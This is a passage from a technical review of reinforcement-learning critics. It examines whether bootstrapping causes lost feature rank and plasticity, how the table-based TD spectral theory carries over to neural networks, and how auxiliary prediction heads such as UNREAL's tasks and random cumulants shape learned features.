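The best evidence that bootstrapping causes lost rank is still Kumar and colleagues' maze experiment, where rank fell with bootstrapped targets but not significantly with exact values. But Gulcehre and colleagues saw rank rise in agents that bootstrapped only from recorded actions. The 2026 studies of rank and plasticity show how much other factors matter, though they do not repeat these comparisons in large networks.

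Bu and colleagues, whose critics kept learning after their rank collapsed, carried out 612 training runs on five simulated robots, mostly with soft actor-critic (SAC). Their main critics had two hidden layers of 2,048 units and took 2, 4, 8 or 16 gradient steps for each step in the environment. The table shows how far the effective rank, in its entropy version, fell from its highest value after learning began. The runs lasted up to 30,000 steps:

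| Robot | 2 updates per step | 4 updates | 8 updates | 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 61% | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| Walker2d | 14% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Humanoid | 1% | 5% | 4% | 17% |
| HalfCheetah | 6% | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Hopper | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

All these critics bootstrapped in the same way, so bootstrapping alone does not determine how much rank a critic loses. With more updates, critics lost more rank in Walker2d, as Kumar and colleagues would expect, but there was little difference in HalfCheetah or Hopper.

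The design of the network also affects how much rank is lost. Bu and colleagues took the Walker2d critic trained with four updates per step and added layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations for every input. By the end of these longer runs, rank had fallen by a median of 5%, compared with 25% without layer normalisation, even though the targets were still bootstrapped.

A network can also lose capacity without reinforcement learning. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits to match the outputs of a random network. They then kept training the same weights to match a new random network, and repeated this for 30 sets of targets in total. Smaller networks got worse at fitting new targets, while the largest, with about a million weights, got better. Changing targets are therefore enough to cause capacity loss in a small network. Targets change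 under bootstrapping, but they also change under Monte Carlo regression whenever the policy improves.

When rewards are absent, whether bootstrapping causes the loss of rank depends on how rank is measured. In Lyle and Rowland's model with many fixed readouts, TD learning and Monte Carlo regression both shrink the features to 0, so the feature rank falls to 0 as well. Only TD learning lowers the effective rank.

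Lyle and colleagues used this model to explain why feature rank collapsed in several agents playing Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards are very rare. The collapse was most severe in QR-DQN, which has many outputs that predict different quantiles of the return. With no reward, all those outputs push the features toward 0. In this explanation, the lack of reward causes the collapse, and bootstrapping need not be involved.

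*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general theory of lost plasticity, based on fitted Q-iteration with a growing store of past data. A sufficiently large network with random initial weights has a full-rank tangent kernel with probability 1. In later rounds, training starts from weights fitted to the previous targets, so this guarantee no longer holds. Losing the guarantee does not prove the rank falls, and the paper's experiments do not measure the kernel's rank.

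The second part of the theory is about the size of the gradient. Suppose the network has minimised its loss on k − 1 episodes and then receives one more. The gradient of the old loss is 0 at the current weights, so the gradient of the new loss is

(1/k) × the gradient on the newest episode + a term for the change in targets

With 1,000 episodes in the store, the newest one has a weight of only 0.001. Wu and colleagues argue that such weak gradients can leave the network stuck near saddle points. Their argument sets the second term to 0, which is exact only for the last step of an episode, where the target is just the reward. At earlier steps, the moving bootstrapped targets add their own gradient. The factor of 1/k would also appear in Monte Carlo regression on a growing dataset, so this part of the theory gives no reason to think that bootstrapping causes the loss of rank.

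One remedy is to sample recent data more often. The weight of each recorded transition falls linearly with age until it reaches a minimum of 0.1. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to run, this raised the average return from 190 to 229. Favouring old data instead led to smaller gradients, more units with almost no gradient, and lower returns. These results fit the theory, but a quadratic decay, which favours recent data more strongly, gave an average return of only 133. Favouring recent data evidently has drawbacks that are missing from the theory.

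### Does low rank lower performance?

Gulcehre and colleagues found that the link between rank and score in offline agents mostly disappeared when they tested a wider range of settings. Lyle and colleagues found a clearer link in online agents. In Atari games where Rainbow did not reach human level, agents with low feature rank scored less than half the human average, and those with high rank tended to do better. One agent, playing a version of Pong without negative rewards, made progress only after its rank recovered from a collapse. They conclude that a sufficiently high rank is necessary for learning but does not guarantee it. The comparison between games is weak evidence for this, because rare rewards could cause both low rank and low scores.

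In games with frequent rewards, a critic can also lose some of its ability to learn without a clear drop in feature rank. Lyle and colleagues tested how well saved copies of DQN, QR-DQN and Rainbow agents from different points in training could fit random targets. Later copies were modestly worse at this in most games, but feature rank fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards.

Their remedy, Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), adds several linear heads to the features. Training pushes each head toward a multiple of the output it gave at the start. The extra loss for an input x is

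Σᵢ [gᵢ(x; θ) − βgᵢ(x; θ₀)]²

where gᵢ is the output of head i, θ₀ holds the initial weights and θ the current ones. The main experiments used 10 heads and β = 100. The features cannot all shrink to 0, because the heads need them to produce large outputs that differ between states.

InFeR tended to raise feature rank, and it improved Rainbow's results overall on 57 Atari games. The gain was especially large in Montezuma's Revenge, but learning slowed in some games, such as Asteroids. With double DQN, the average gain was slight, and only games with sparse rewards improved significantly.

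A control experiment suggests that InFeR's benefit does not come from the extra rank. Lyle and colleagues gave Rainbow's readout the outputs of a fixed random network alongside the learned features. This gave the readout more directions to work with, but the agent scored about the same as ordinary Rainbow. InFeR must therefore help by changing how the earlier layers learn. InFeR can also take up capacity that the value function needs. In games where it had lowered scores, doubling the width of the penultimate layer reduced the harm and sometimes turned it into a gain.

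In Bu and colleagues' tests, layer normalisation kept the rank high and nearly all units active but did not improve returns. In the 15 pairs of Walker2d runs where neither critic diverged, the median return was 85 with layer normalisation and 252 without it. Rank and performance clearly moved in opposite directions here, but layer normalisation changes much more than rank, so the result does not show that high rank is harmful.

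Restricting how a critic's weights can change can make it more accurate when its targets are bootstrapped, even if the same restriction hurts ordinary regression. In *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026) froze a critic's random initial weights and trained only a low-rank addition to them. They compared this with training all the weights in a small artificial problem. Training all the weights gave the lowest error when the targets were the true values. When the targets were bootstrapped and the data came from a different policy, low-rank additions gave lower errors, and rank 1 worked best. The method limits the rank of the weight changes, not the rank of the features, which can still vary in many directions because of the frozen weights.

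The evidence supports a claim of harm only in extreme cases, where the features have collapsed to almost nothing and the critic cannot learn until they recover. In milder cases, none of these experiments shows that raising the rank alone improves performance.

### Rank as a warning sign

Low rank could still be a useful warning even if it does no harm. Bu and colleagues stopped a run when its critic loss exceeded 100 million or its average absolute value estimate exceeded 1 million. With four updates per step, this happened within 80,000 steps in 31 of 64 Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 Ant runs. They then checked which measurements at step 15,000, before any of these runs had stopped, could predict the outcome. A score of 1 means that the signal ranked every run that would diverge above every run that would not, and 0.5 is chance:

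| Signal at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Size of value estimates | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Fall in effective rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of inactive units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The share of inactive units did not help predict divergence. Its scores are below 0.5 because of how the test fits its predictions, and without fitting they are 0.53 and 0.43. Falling rank predicted divergence about as well as growing values did.

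Lost rank and diverging value estimates may be parts of the same process. Bu and colleagues closely examined 24 diverging runs. Value estimates departed from their earlier pattern in all 24, and rank did so in 14, a median of 500 steps later. That gap is too small to tell which came first.

Runs can diverge without performing poorly. The Walker2d runs that diverged had a median best return of 486, compared with 424 for the others. Their fast-growing values had not yet made the agents worse when the program stopped the runs.

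### Can a network recover?

Bu and colleagues call rank collapse recoverable because their HalfCheetah agents kept improving after it. With 16 updates per step, 78% of the critic's units were inactive, but the median return still rose from 25 to 426 by step 60,000. The rank itself did not recover. In one group of runs, it fell from 415 to 120 as learning began, then fell only about 5% further. We therefore can't tell from these runs whether agents can keep improving after the later, larger falls seen in Walker2d and Ant.

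A new critic might also have learned faster. When Bu and colleagues repeatedly replaced both HalfCheetah critics with new ones, the agents had a median return of 1,229 at step 60,000, compared with 506 for matching runs without resets. All six agents with resets did better than their matching runs at that point, but performance dropped temporarily after each reset, and the average advantage from step 20,000 onward was uncertain. A reset also removes old value estimates and the optimiser's stored statistics, so the gain may not have come from restoring rank.

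Growing value estimates can fall again without intervention, so the claim that they are not recoverable is too strong. Bu and colleagues took four Ant runs that had not diverged and continued them to 200,000 steps. The average size of the value estimates peaked at between 8,000 and 70,000, then fell more than tenfold, though in three of the runs it was rising again by the end. Nobody knows whether the diverging runs would have recovered, because the program stopped them. In one of four longer HalfCheetah runs, values grew past 6,000 and the return fell from 932 to −355, which is some evidence of harm. In the other three, values stayed below about 300 and returns ended at or near their best.

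Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how well networks could fit new targets throughout training. They trained SAC agents on three simulated robot tasks, with random noise in the observations or actions. To test a critic, they added a random offset between −1 and 1 to each of its current outputs and trained it toward the shifted values. They measured plasticity as the fraction of the initial error that the critic removed in a fixed number of steps.

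A critic's plasticity, or fitting ability, is not a reliable guide to performance either. On a task where a four-legged robot had to run, most agents that did no better than random had critics with almost no plasticity left. But on an easier task with a two-legged walker, observation noise made critics more plastic on average, and agents with more plastic critics scored slightly lower.

Most of the loss happened early in training. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps restored plasticity, and the drop after each reset became smaller. The advantage of agents with resets over ordinary SAC also grew as observation noise increased. In the noisiest version of the four-legged task, ordinary SAC's value estimates diverged and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that, in noisy environments, keeping TD learning stable matters more than preventing a gradual loss of plasticity.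 Resets alone worked better than resets with layer normalisation at every noise level.

So critics can keep learning at low rank, and resets can restore their ability to fit targets after they lose it. It is still unclear whether a critic can recover on its own from a large drop in rank late in training.

### A matched experiment

To isolate bootstrapping, researchers could record one TD run in full, including its data batches, policies and targets, and then train two more critics on the same batches in the same order:

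- One would learn the true values of the recorded policies, estimated from enough simulated episodes to remove most of the noise. Its targets would change as the policy improved, but would not contain any critic's estimates.
- The other would learn the recorded TD targets from different initial weights. (With the same initial weights, it would simply repeat the original run.) Its targets would contain another critic's errors but not its own.

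If only the original critic lost rank, the cause would be feedback from its own errors. If both critics trained on TD targets lost rank, those targets would be enough to cause the loss, whichever network produced them. A similar loss in all three critics would point to changing targets or ordinary network training. Repeating the experiment with several sets of initial weights, with and without layer normalisation, would show how much the answer depends on the network.

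Testing whether lost rank does harm requires changing the rank without changing the predictions. One way is to insert a trainable linear layer just before the readout in two copies of a trained critic. The layer would start as the identity matrix in one copy and as a projection onto a few directions, including the readout weights w, in the other. The projection would lower the rank of the features but leave every output the same. If both copies then learned new value functions equally fast, low rank by itself would not explain why a critic learns slowly.

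## Do the results for tables and linear models hold in neural networks?

Most of the theorems so far assume that training can change the features of one state without changing those of the others. In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so an update that raises the value of one state usually changes the values of similar states too, an effect called interference.

### Where the spectral argument breaks

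If the learning steps are very small and all states get equal weight, TD training changes a network's values according to

dV/dt = K(r + γPV − V)

where K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry in row s and column s′ measures how strongly an update at s′ moves the value of s. For a table, K is the identity matrix. For a network with a fixed K, the error shrinks as exp(−tK(I − γP)), so it fades along the eigenvectors of K(I − γP) instead of those of P. As Lyle's thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, points out, there is in general no formula that gives these eigenvectors from those of K and P.

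The difference can be large. Take the two-state chain with P = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.5, 0.5]] and γ = 0.5, and suppose that every update to one state moves the other state half as far:

| Critic | Slowest error to fade | Rate | Fastest error to fade | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (1, −5) | 0.8 |
| With interference | (13, −1) | 0.4 | (1, 1) | 0.75 |

The constant error, which is the same in both states, lasts longest in the table but fades first with enough interference. Interference makes each update also reduce the other state's error when the two errors are equal, but increase it when they have opposite signs. In this chain, the order reverses once an update changes the other state's value by more than about 23% of the change in the updated state's value.

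K(I − γP) can also have negative eigenvalues, and then part of the error grows. If K is fixed and invertible, this can't happen when training weights each state by how often the policy visits it. Agents that learn from old data don't weight states this way.

Another step in the arguments about features fails in neural networks. With a solved readout, free features keep their lengths and angles because the TD errors are uncorrelated with them. In a network, the shared weights spread each error over similar states before it changes the features. The spread errors can be correlated with the features, which can then shrink or merge.

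The results about where training can stop carry over better. If the network can still adjust each state's features in any direction, however unevenly, it stops only where a table would. But interference can change which of those points are stable, so training may no longer settle on the top invariant subspace. A network with too few weights can also stop at points where a table would keep learning.

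### When the features do not move at all

*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) studies networks with infinitely wide hidden layers. It proves that K stays constant throughout training, even when the data batches change and a target network supplies the targets. This gives an exact formula for the critic's values after any sequence of batches.

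Between target updates, the error relative to the frozen targets decays along the eigenvectors of K alone. P affects learning only when the program computes new targets.

In this limit, each weight moves so little that the features stay at their random initial values, but the small changes together produce a new value function. Theories of learned features therefore don't apply. St-Arnaud and colleagues used their formula in place of a network in one small grid puzzle where the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The training loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell back to near zero. So a critic can fit its targets without learning any features, although the features of critics used in practice clearly change.

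### What one TD step does to a hidden layer

Li and colleagues analyse networks of finite width in environments designed to make the useful features easy to identify. At each of the H stages in an episode, the agent sees a point x on a sphere in d dimensions and chooses an action. The next point is almost uniformly random, but its distribution depends slightly on some hidden quadratic functions of x. One example of such a function is the squared coordinate of x along an unknown direction, minus its average.

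Whatever the next stage's critic outputs, the average TD target for action a then has the form

c_a + xᵀC_a x

where c_a is a number and C_a is a matrix built from the hidden quadratics. Apart from constants, these quadratics are all that the current state reveals about the next one. Learning them therefore means learning part of the environment's transitions.

Each stage has its own critic with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The initial weights are random but arranged in pairs so every output starts at 0. The program collects new episodes, takes one gradient step on all the weights, and copies the updated weights to the target network.

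The first step with an informative target turns the hidden units toward the quadratic signal. Let w be a unit's input weights, with length 1, and suppose its readout weight is positive for an action with matrix C. On average, that action's quadratic signal moves w in the direction

2Cw − (wᵀCw)w

For example, let C have 1 and −1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the signal is x₁² − x₂². A unit with w = (0.71, 0.71) and a positive readout weight moves in the direction (1.41, −1.41), toward the first axis, where the signal is highest. With a negative readout weight, it would turn toward the second axis. The constant part of the target changes only the length of w.

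To show that the hidden layer has learned something, Li and colleagues keep the initial readout and compare its output before and after the step. They prove that the change is positively correlated with the quadratic signal if the signal is strong enough, the batch large enough and the network wide enough.

They also compare the full update with one that trains only the readout and biases, using the same initial weights, data and targets. Without sampling noise and in the limit of many units, the full update adds 2(d + 1) times as much of the quadratic signal to the critic's output as readout training does. Of these 2(d + 1) parts, 2d + 1 come from the hidden weights and one comes from the readout. With ten-dimensional observations, the ratio is 22. If there are also two stages and two actions, the full update learns about 0.38% of the signal in one step, while readout training learns about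 0.017%.

This is an advantage in speed. A wide enough layer of random ReLU units can already approximate these quadratics, so training only the readout could catch up given more steps. The hidden units also move very little, by at most a multiple of 1/√m each in a layer of m units, which keeps the analysis close to the infinitely wide case.

### How an inaccurate critic can teach an earlier stage

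In a second result, Li and colleagues give the agent two actions and a reward only at the last stage. One action earns more when that stage's hidden quadratic, g, is positive, and the other earns more when g is negative. If the agent acts at random throughout, every action at every earlier stage has the same value, 1/2, so an ordinary evaluation of the random policy would only train the earlier critics to predict that constant.

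The TD targets here use the highest estimate at the next stage. Suppose the last critic estimates the two actions' values as c + βg and c − βg, for some positive β, so the higher estimate is c + β|g|. The earlier action slightly changes the probabilities of positive and negative g. Because g can be much further above 0 than below it, shifting probability toward positive values raises the average of |g|. The earlier critic's target therefore depends on its own state and action, although its stage has no reward.

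This works even if the last critic is inaccurate. If its β is a hundredth of the correct size, the earlier stage still receives the right pattern, at a hundredth of the strength. The last stage starts learning at the first update, the stage before it can start at the second, and all the stages then improve together. Li and colleagues prove that the error falls exponentially with the number of updates, down to a level set by the sample size and network width. They ignore any error that is the same for both actions, since it does not affect the agent's choice.

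However, the setting is very favourable. Each stage has its own network, so learning at one stage cannot disturb another, which excludes much of the interference found in ordinary critics. The signal is built into the environment, the agent explores at random, and every update uses new data. But the signal becomes extremely weak far from the reward. With four-dimensional observations and one hidden quadratic per stage, an action's effect on the optimal value shrinks at least 96-fold with each stage further from the reward.

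Li and colleagues report no experiments. Their theorems show only that the hidden layer learns the quadratic in its target, not every quadratic that governs the transitions. In that respect, the result fits both the first and second views.

### Features and readout learning together

*Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, by Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos, keeps the features free but lets them learn at the same time as the readout, at any two learning rates. Let Ξ hold each state's long-run share of visits, and define the error

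E = ½(Φw − V)ᵀ Ξ(I − γP)(Φw − V)

where V is the true value function. If the environment is reversible, the matrix Ξ(I − γP) is symmetric. TD learning is then exactly gradient descent on E, so E never rises when the steps are small enough.

Unlike most of the spectral results, this one also holds in a neural network. By the chain rule, the TD update and the gradient of E pass through the same weights, so they still agree no matter how the network shares those weights between states. But the result requires a fixed policy and an agent that moves reversibly, and few trained agents do.

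The result is also about predictions, which don't determine most of the features. E can be low even when the error is large, because an error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ contributes to E in proportion to 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.99, a constant error (λ = 1) contributes only 1% as much as an equally large error with λ = 0.

Tang and Munos simulated the equations in 100 random environments, most of which were probably not reversible. E tended to fall, though not at every step. It fell faster when the readout learned ten times as fast as the features, and fastest when the readout was always solved. In Atari, however, faster readouts usually hurt performance.

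They also varied the number of random rewards that the critic predicted, using 30 states and two features. With more rewards, the features captured more of the leading structure of the transitions. Eight rewards were enough for a score above 0.8, where the maximum for a symmetric P is 1. The identity-cumulant theorems need as many cumulants as states, but this result suggests that their conclusions may hold approximately with far fewer. In the paper's Atari experiments, they measured game scores but did not check whether the features had this structure.

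### Smoothness and memorisation

The deep-network evidence in Lyle's 2022 thesis is about how far learning about one state carries over to others. If the eigenvectors are perpendicular, the average squared TD error weights each part of the value error by (1 − γλ)², where λ is that part's eigenvalue. With γ = 0.99, an error with eigenvalue 0 counts 10,000 times as much as an equally large constant error. Early training therefore puts most weight on values that change sharply from one step to the next. Early targets also consist mostly of immediate rewards, which can differ a lot between similar states.

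Lyle argues that a network fits such targets by learning to treat states separately, and that it continues to do so after the targets become smoother. In a small test, networks first learned rapidly oscillating functions and then a value function. They interpolated badly between the states they had trained on.

To measure the effect in agents, Lyle sampled transitions, took one training step on each, and recorded in a matrix how much each step changed the network's output in every sampled state. The update rank is the number of singular values of this matrix above a small threshold. If the critic is a table, each step changes the output for only one state and the rank is high. If the critic has a single weight, every step changes all the outputs in the same pattern and the rank is 1.

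In DQN agents playing Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank rose considerably over the first 5 million frames, and the matrices became more like those of a table. Without rewards, the update rank stayed low. The update rank can rise while the effective rank falls, because the update rank also reflects what the earlier layers can change.

A second experiment used ProcGen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. One of the algorithms trains its policy and critic in separate networks. Early in training, the critic network had a higher update rank than the policy network in every game. This fits the idea that TD learning discourages generalisation, but the two networks also had different outputs and loss functions. A critic trained on Monte Carlo returns would have been a better comparison.

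Lyle then trained new networks to imitate finished agents. In four Atari games, the new networks chose actions more consistently than the original agents when images were noisy or blended with other images. Those that copied the agent's actions also matched or nearly matched its score in three of the games. The original agents' poor robustness therefore depended on how they had learned their behavior, which includes the changing policy as well as bootstrapping. On ProcGen, imitation slightly narrowed the gap between familiar and new levels in most games, but the results were mixed where the gap was large.

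If critics do become more like tables as they learn, the table equations may describe them better late in training. Update rank is not enough to confirm this, because it doesn't measure which directions the features span.

### Direct tests of the spectral predictions

*Eigensubspace of Temporal-Difference Dynamics and How It Improves Value Approximation* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested one prediction of the table equations in FrozenLake, a small grid game whose true values could be estimated. Under a fixed policy, the value error first approached a constant function and then vanished, as predicted.

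They turned this into a penalty for deep critics, equal to the variance of the TD errors in a batch. The average squared error is the squared mean plus the variance, so the penalty makes training remove uneven errors before the constant one. Adding it to SAC raised scores by an average of 16.6% on a benchmark of 26 simulated control tasks, and on 20 of them the method beat all the others tested.

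The scores show that the penalty is useful, but they are weak evidence for the theory. Reducing the variance of the errors could help for other reasons, and the constant function is an eigenvector of every transition matrix. He et al. did not examine the critics' features.

*Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) studies the states an agent reaches, not its critic's features. It proves that, for wide two-layer policy networks in deterministic environments, these states lie on a surface whose dimension grows at most linearly with the number of action dimensions, however many numbers describe each state. Estimates from four simulated robots agreed with the bound. This could affect the critic's features, since the critic trains only on states the agent reaches. But even a one-dimensional curve can bend through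 many directions, so the bound does not limit the features' rank or show whether they match the eigenvectors of P.

The evidence on the main predictions is uneven:

| Prediction | Evidence from neural networks |
|---|---|
| Different targets produce different features | Confirmed in a four-room maze, with further support from Atari |
| TD critics generalise less between states as they learn from frequent rewards | Supported on Atari, but without a Monte Carlo comparison |
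| The last value error to fade is nearly constant | Seen in one small grid game, not established for deep critics |
| A faster readout improves learning | Failed on Atari |
| Features keep their lengths and angles | Does not hold for ordinary agents, which also do not solve the readout at every step |
| TD features approach the top eigenvectors of P | Untested in deep critics |
| TD and Monte Carlo features span different subspaces, as the formulas predict | Untested in deep critics |

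No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a deep critic's features with the eigenvectors of P. In Lyle and Rowland's simulations, the features ended up at the least smooth eigenvector when the readout learned at a normal rate, which is some reason to doubt that the results hold in neural networks.

Researchers could test this directly in a maze with a few hundred squares, where they can compute P exactly and show the network an image of each square. They could train the critic on several cumulants under a fixed policy, then measure how far its features are from the top eigenvectors of P and from the slowest directions of K(I − γP), computing K from the network's gradients. If the features were closer to the slowest directions than to the eigenvectors of P, interference would explain at least part of the departure from the table theory.

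## What auxiliary reward and value predictions add

Many agents train extra heads on the critic's features. One head might predict the next reward, and another the value function of a different cumulant. The agent usually doesn't use these predictions to choose actions, so the extra heads can help only by changing the layers they share with the critic.

Each of the four views gives a reason why auxiliary predictions should affect the features. If features follow their targets, every new target should widen the features' span. If TD learning encodes the environment's transitions, several heads should capture more of them than one. If bootstrapping lowers the rank, extra bootstrapped heads could lower it further, unless their targets keep the features distinct. And if low rank comes from ordinary regression with few outputs, adding outputs with independent targets should raise the rank even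 without bootstrapping.

### What each kind of head adds to the span

Take an environment with three states, L, R and G. From L or R the agent moves to G, and from G it goes back to L or R with equal probability. It gets a reward of 1 in G, and the critic's discount is 0.5. Several heads could predict the following functions:

| Prediction | L | R | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main value function | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
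| Immediate reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value with a discount of 0.9 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| Value of a cumulant that is 1 in L and 0 elsewhere | 1.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Value under a policy that never leaves R | 0.57 | 0 | 1.14 |

One feature is enough to represent the main value function. Predicting the immediate reward requires a second, but adding a head with a discount of 0.9 doesn't require a third, because two features can express every function that has the same value in L and R. The value function for any discount γ is r + γPr + γ²P²r + …, and the immediate reward is the case γ = 0. Value functions that differ only in their discount therefore all lie in the smallest invariant subspace of P that contains r.

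The last two heads do separate L from R. A different cumulant can add any direction, since every function u is the value function of the cumulant u − γPu. Heads for other policies under the true reward are more restricted, because their targets lie in the value polytope. However, the critic may need those value functions later.

Adding more targets does not always help. Dabney and colleagues point out that when the number of features is limited, each new task forces a trade-off between the errors on all the tasks.

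### Three ways a head can raise the score

An extra head might raise an agent's score by widening the span of its features, but there are other possible reasons. To test for a wider span, one can freeze the features and check whether a new linear readout fits the relevant value functions better than a readout from features learned without the extra head.

An auxiliary head may instead give the shared layers more training signal. Until an agent finds a reward, its value targets are near 0, so the critic's gradient soon fades. A head with nonzero targets keeps training the shared layers, which might then learn to recognise walls or enemies sooner. The final features could still span the same space as they would without the head.

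Finally, a head can stop the features from losing rank. InFeR does this by training its heads to keep their outputs close to their initial values, which preserves directions that the network already had.

One head can have all three effects. In the example, the cumulant for L requires a new direction, produces errors to learn from, and stops the features of L and R from merging. We therefore can't tell from a rise in score alone which of these effects helped.

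### UNREAL

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, added three tasks to A3C, an agent that trains a policy and a critic on a shared network. They called the result UNREAL. The tasks were:

- Reward prediction. From three consecutive frames, the network predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero.
- Pixel control. The program divides the image into a 20 × 20 grid, and for each cell a head learns by Q-learning how to change the pixels there as much as possible.
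- Value replay. The critic gets extra training on recent experience.

Half of the examples for reward prediction end in a reward. If the agent gets a reward on one step in 1,000, rewarded steps appear 500 times as often in these examples as in ordinary play. Training the critic on such a sample could bias its value estimates, but the agent uses the reward predictor only to shape features.

On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C. It needed about a tenth of the data to match A3C's best performance. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL reached a mean of 880% of the human score and a median of 250%.

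Each task also helped when Jaderberg and colleagues added it alone. Value replay is the most informative case because it trains the same value function as the main critic. Since it adds no new target, extra training on the existing one must be enough to raise scores.

A comparison on three maze levels shows that the choice of target matters too. Pixel control worked best, followed by predicting the immediate change in the pixels. Reconstructing the whole image sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than A3C alone, even though it has far more targets than reward prediction and produces plenty of gradient. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that reconstruction makes the network concentrate on irrelevant parts of the image rather than on the rarely visible objects that give rewards.

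### Past value functions

In the Atari experiments by Dabney and colleagues, past value functions were the best auxiliary targets. In one version, each head estimated the values of one of the agent's recent policies. In the other, PastMixtures, all the heads had the same target but learned at different speeds, so the slower ones lagged behind. If the policy stopped changing, the PastMixtures heads would all converge to the same function, so they can add directions to the representation only while the values are still changing.

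Dabney and colleagues also tested the span directly, by fitting new readouts of saved features to later value functions. For each kind of head, they compared the error with the agent's scores over the same later period, 5 to 30 million frames ahead:

| Extra heads | Correlation between error and later score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.52 |
| Best achievable values of random cumulants | 0.37 |
| True values of policies trained on random cumulants | −0.29 |
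| Values of past policies | −0.995 |
| PastMixtures | −0.90 |

The two correlations for random cumulants are not statistically significant. The last two are very strong, but features and scores both tend to improve during training, which could produce a strong correlation even if neither affected the other. Dabney and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their test is a much more direct measure of what the features can express than a score is, but it doesn't establish that a better span caused the higher scores.

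Adding PastMixtures to Rainbow improved the mean score but not the median. Rainbow already predicts the whole distribution of returns, which may shape its features in a similar way.

The values of random cumulants were the least helpful auxiliary targets on average, but they gave the best results in some games where exploration is particularly difficult.

### Random cumulants when rewards are rare

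Lyle and Rowland expected random cumulants to help in games with rare rewards because, in their model, the cumulants keep the features from shrinking to 0 when there is no reward.

They tested this by adding random cumulants to Double DQN. They compared this agent with plain Double DQN, REM, QR-DQN and an ensemble whose heads all predicted the main values. The sparse-reward games were Montezuma's Revenge and a version of Pong without negative rewards. The other games were ordinary Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Q*bert.

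Random cumulants generally worked well in the sparse-reward games, especially Montezuma's Revenge. They also improved performance in the other games, where Lyle and Rowland had expected them to hurt it, although learning was unstable in Seaquest. The researchers also hid the small, common rewards in Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Q*bert. No agent reached a reasonable level in these versions, so the evidence on sparse rewards comes from two games.

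The ensemble is a useful control because it has extra heads but no new targets. Random cumulants outperform it, which suggests that the targets matter, not just the number of heads. But when rewards are absent, the ensemble's gradient fades, its features shrink, and its targets add nothing to the span, so the comparison can't separate these three explanations.

The cumulants in the experiment also differed from those in the theorem, which are independent random numbers in each state. The Atari agents used

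100 × (f(next image) − f(current image))

where f is the output of a fixed random network. Under a fixed policy, and ignoring the factor of 100, the value function of this difference is M(P − I)f. It multiplies the part of f along an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ by (λ − 1)/(1 − γλ). An independent random reward has the factor 1/(1 − γλ) instead. With γ = 0.99, the factors are:

| Eigenvalue λ | Independent random reward | Difference between images |
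|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | −0.92 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |

Independent rewards strongly favour slowly changing functions, while the differences slightly weaken those functions and remove the constant function. The random network gives similar outputs for similar images, so f may already change slowly. Each head also learned the values of the best policy for its own cumulant, not those of the agent's current policy. The Atari results support the broad idea that nonzero targets help when rewards are rare, but they provide little evidence about whether the features approached the singular vectors in the theorem.

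### Which cumulants to choose

An agent can't predict one cumulant for every state in a large environment, so it has to manage with fewer. Le Lan and colleagues prove a bound on how well random cumulants work under Monte Carlo training. Suppose there are d features and T cumulants with independent normal entries, and let p = T − d be the number of extra cumulants. The bound limits the expected distance, measured by the sine of an angle, between the learned span and the top d left singular vectors of the successor representation M. This distance is at most

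√(d/(p − 1)) × σ_{d+1}/σ_d + (e√T/p) × √(Σ_{j>d} σⱼ²)/σ_d

where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of M in decreasing order and e is about 2.72.

The bound depends on how many more cumulants than features there are and how quickly the singular values fall. In a maze with 104 squares, five features and 105 cumulants, the bound is 0.30 if the other 99 singular values are all a tenth of the fifth. If they are half of the fifth, the bound is 1.50, which gives no information because a sine can't exceed 1. Random cumulants should therefore work best when a few directions dominate the successor representation. Adding cumulants lowers the bound slowly, and getting it below 0.1 takes at least about 100 more cumulants than features.

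Someone who knows the environment can choose much better cumulants. If there are as many cumulants as features, both Monte Carlo and TD training can fit all the targets, and the features then span the columns of MG. The best G depends on which span one wants:

- Monte Carlo readouts work best on average with the top left singular vectors of M. The matrix M turns each right singular vector into a multiple of the matching left one, so the cumulants should be the top right singular vectors.
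- For TD learning, Le Lan and colleagues aim for the top invariant subspace of M. Since M maps this subspace into itself, the cumulants should be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace as the desired features.

In the two-state chain with γ = 0.5, the recommended cumulant for Monte Carlo is (0.92, 0.40), which produces the feature (0.84, 0.54). For TD, it is (0.71, 0.71), which produces a feature identical to the cumulant. The TD recommendation is less well supported, because Le Lan and colleagues assume that the top invariant subspace is a good target, although it is not generally the best span for a TD readout. Both choices require knowledge of the transitions, which the features are supposed to capture.

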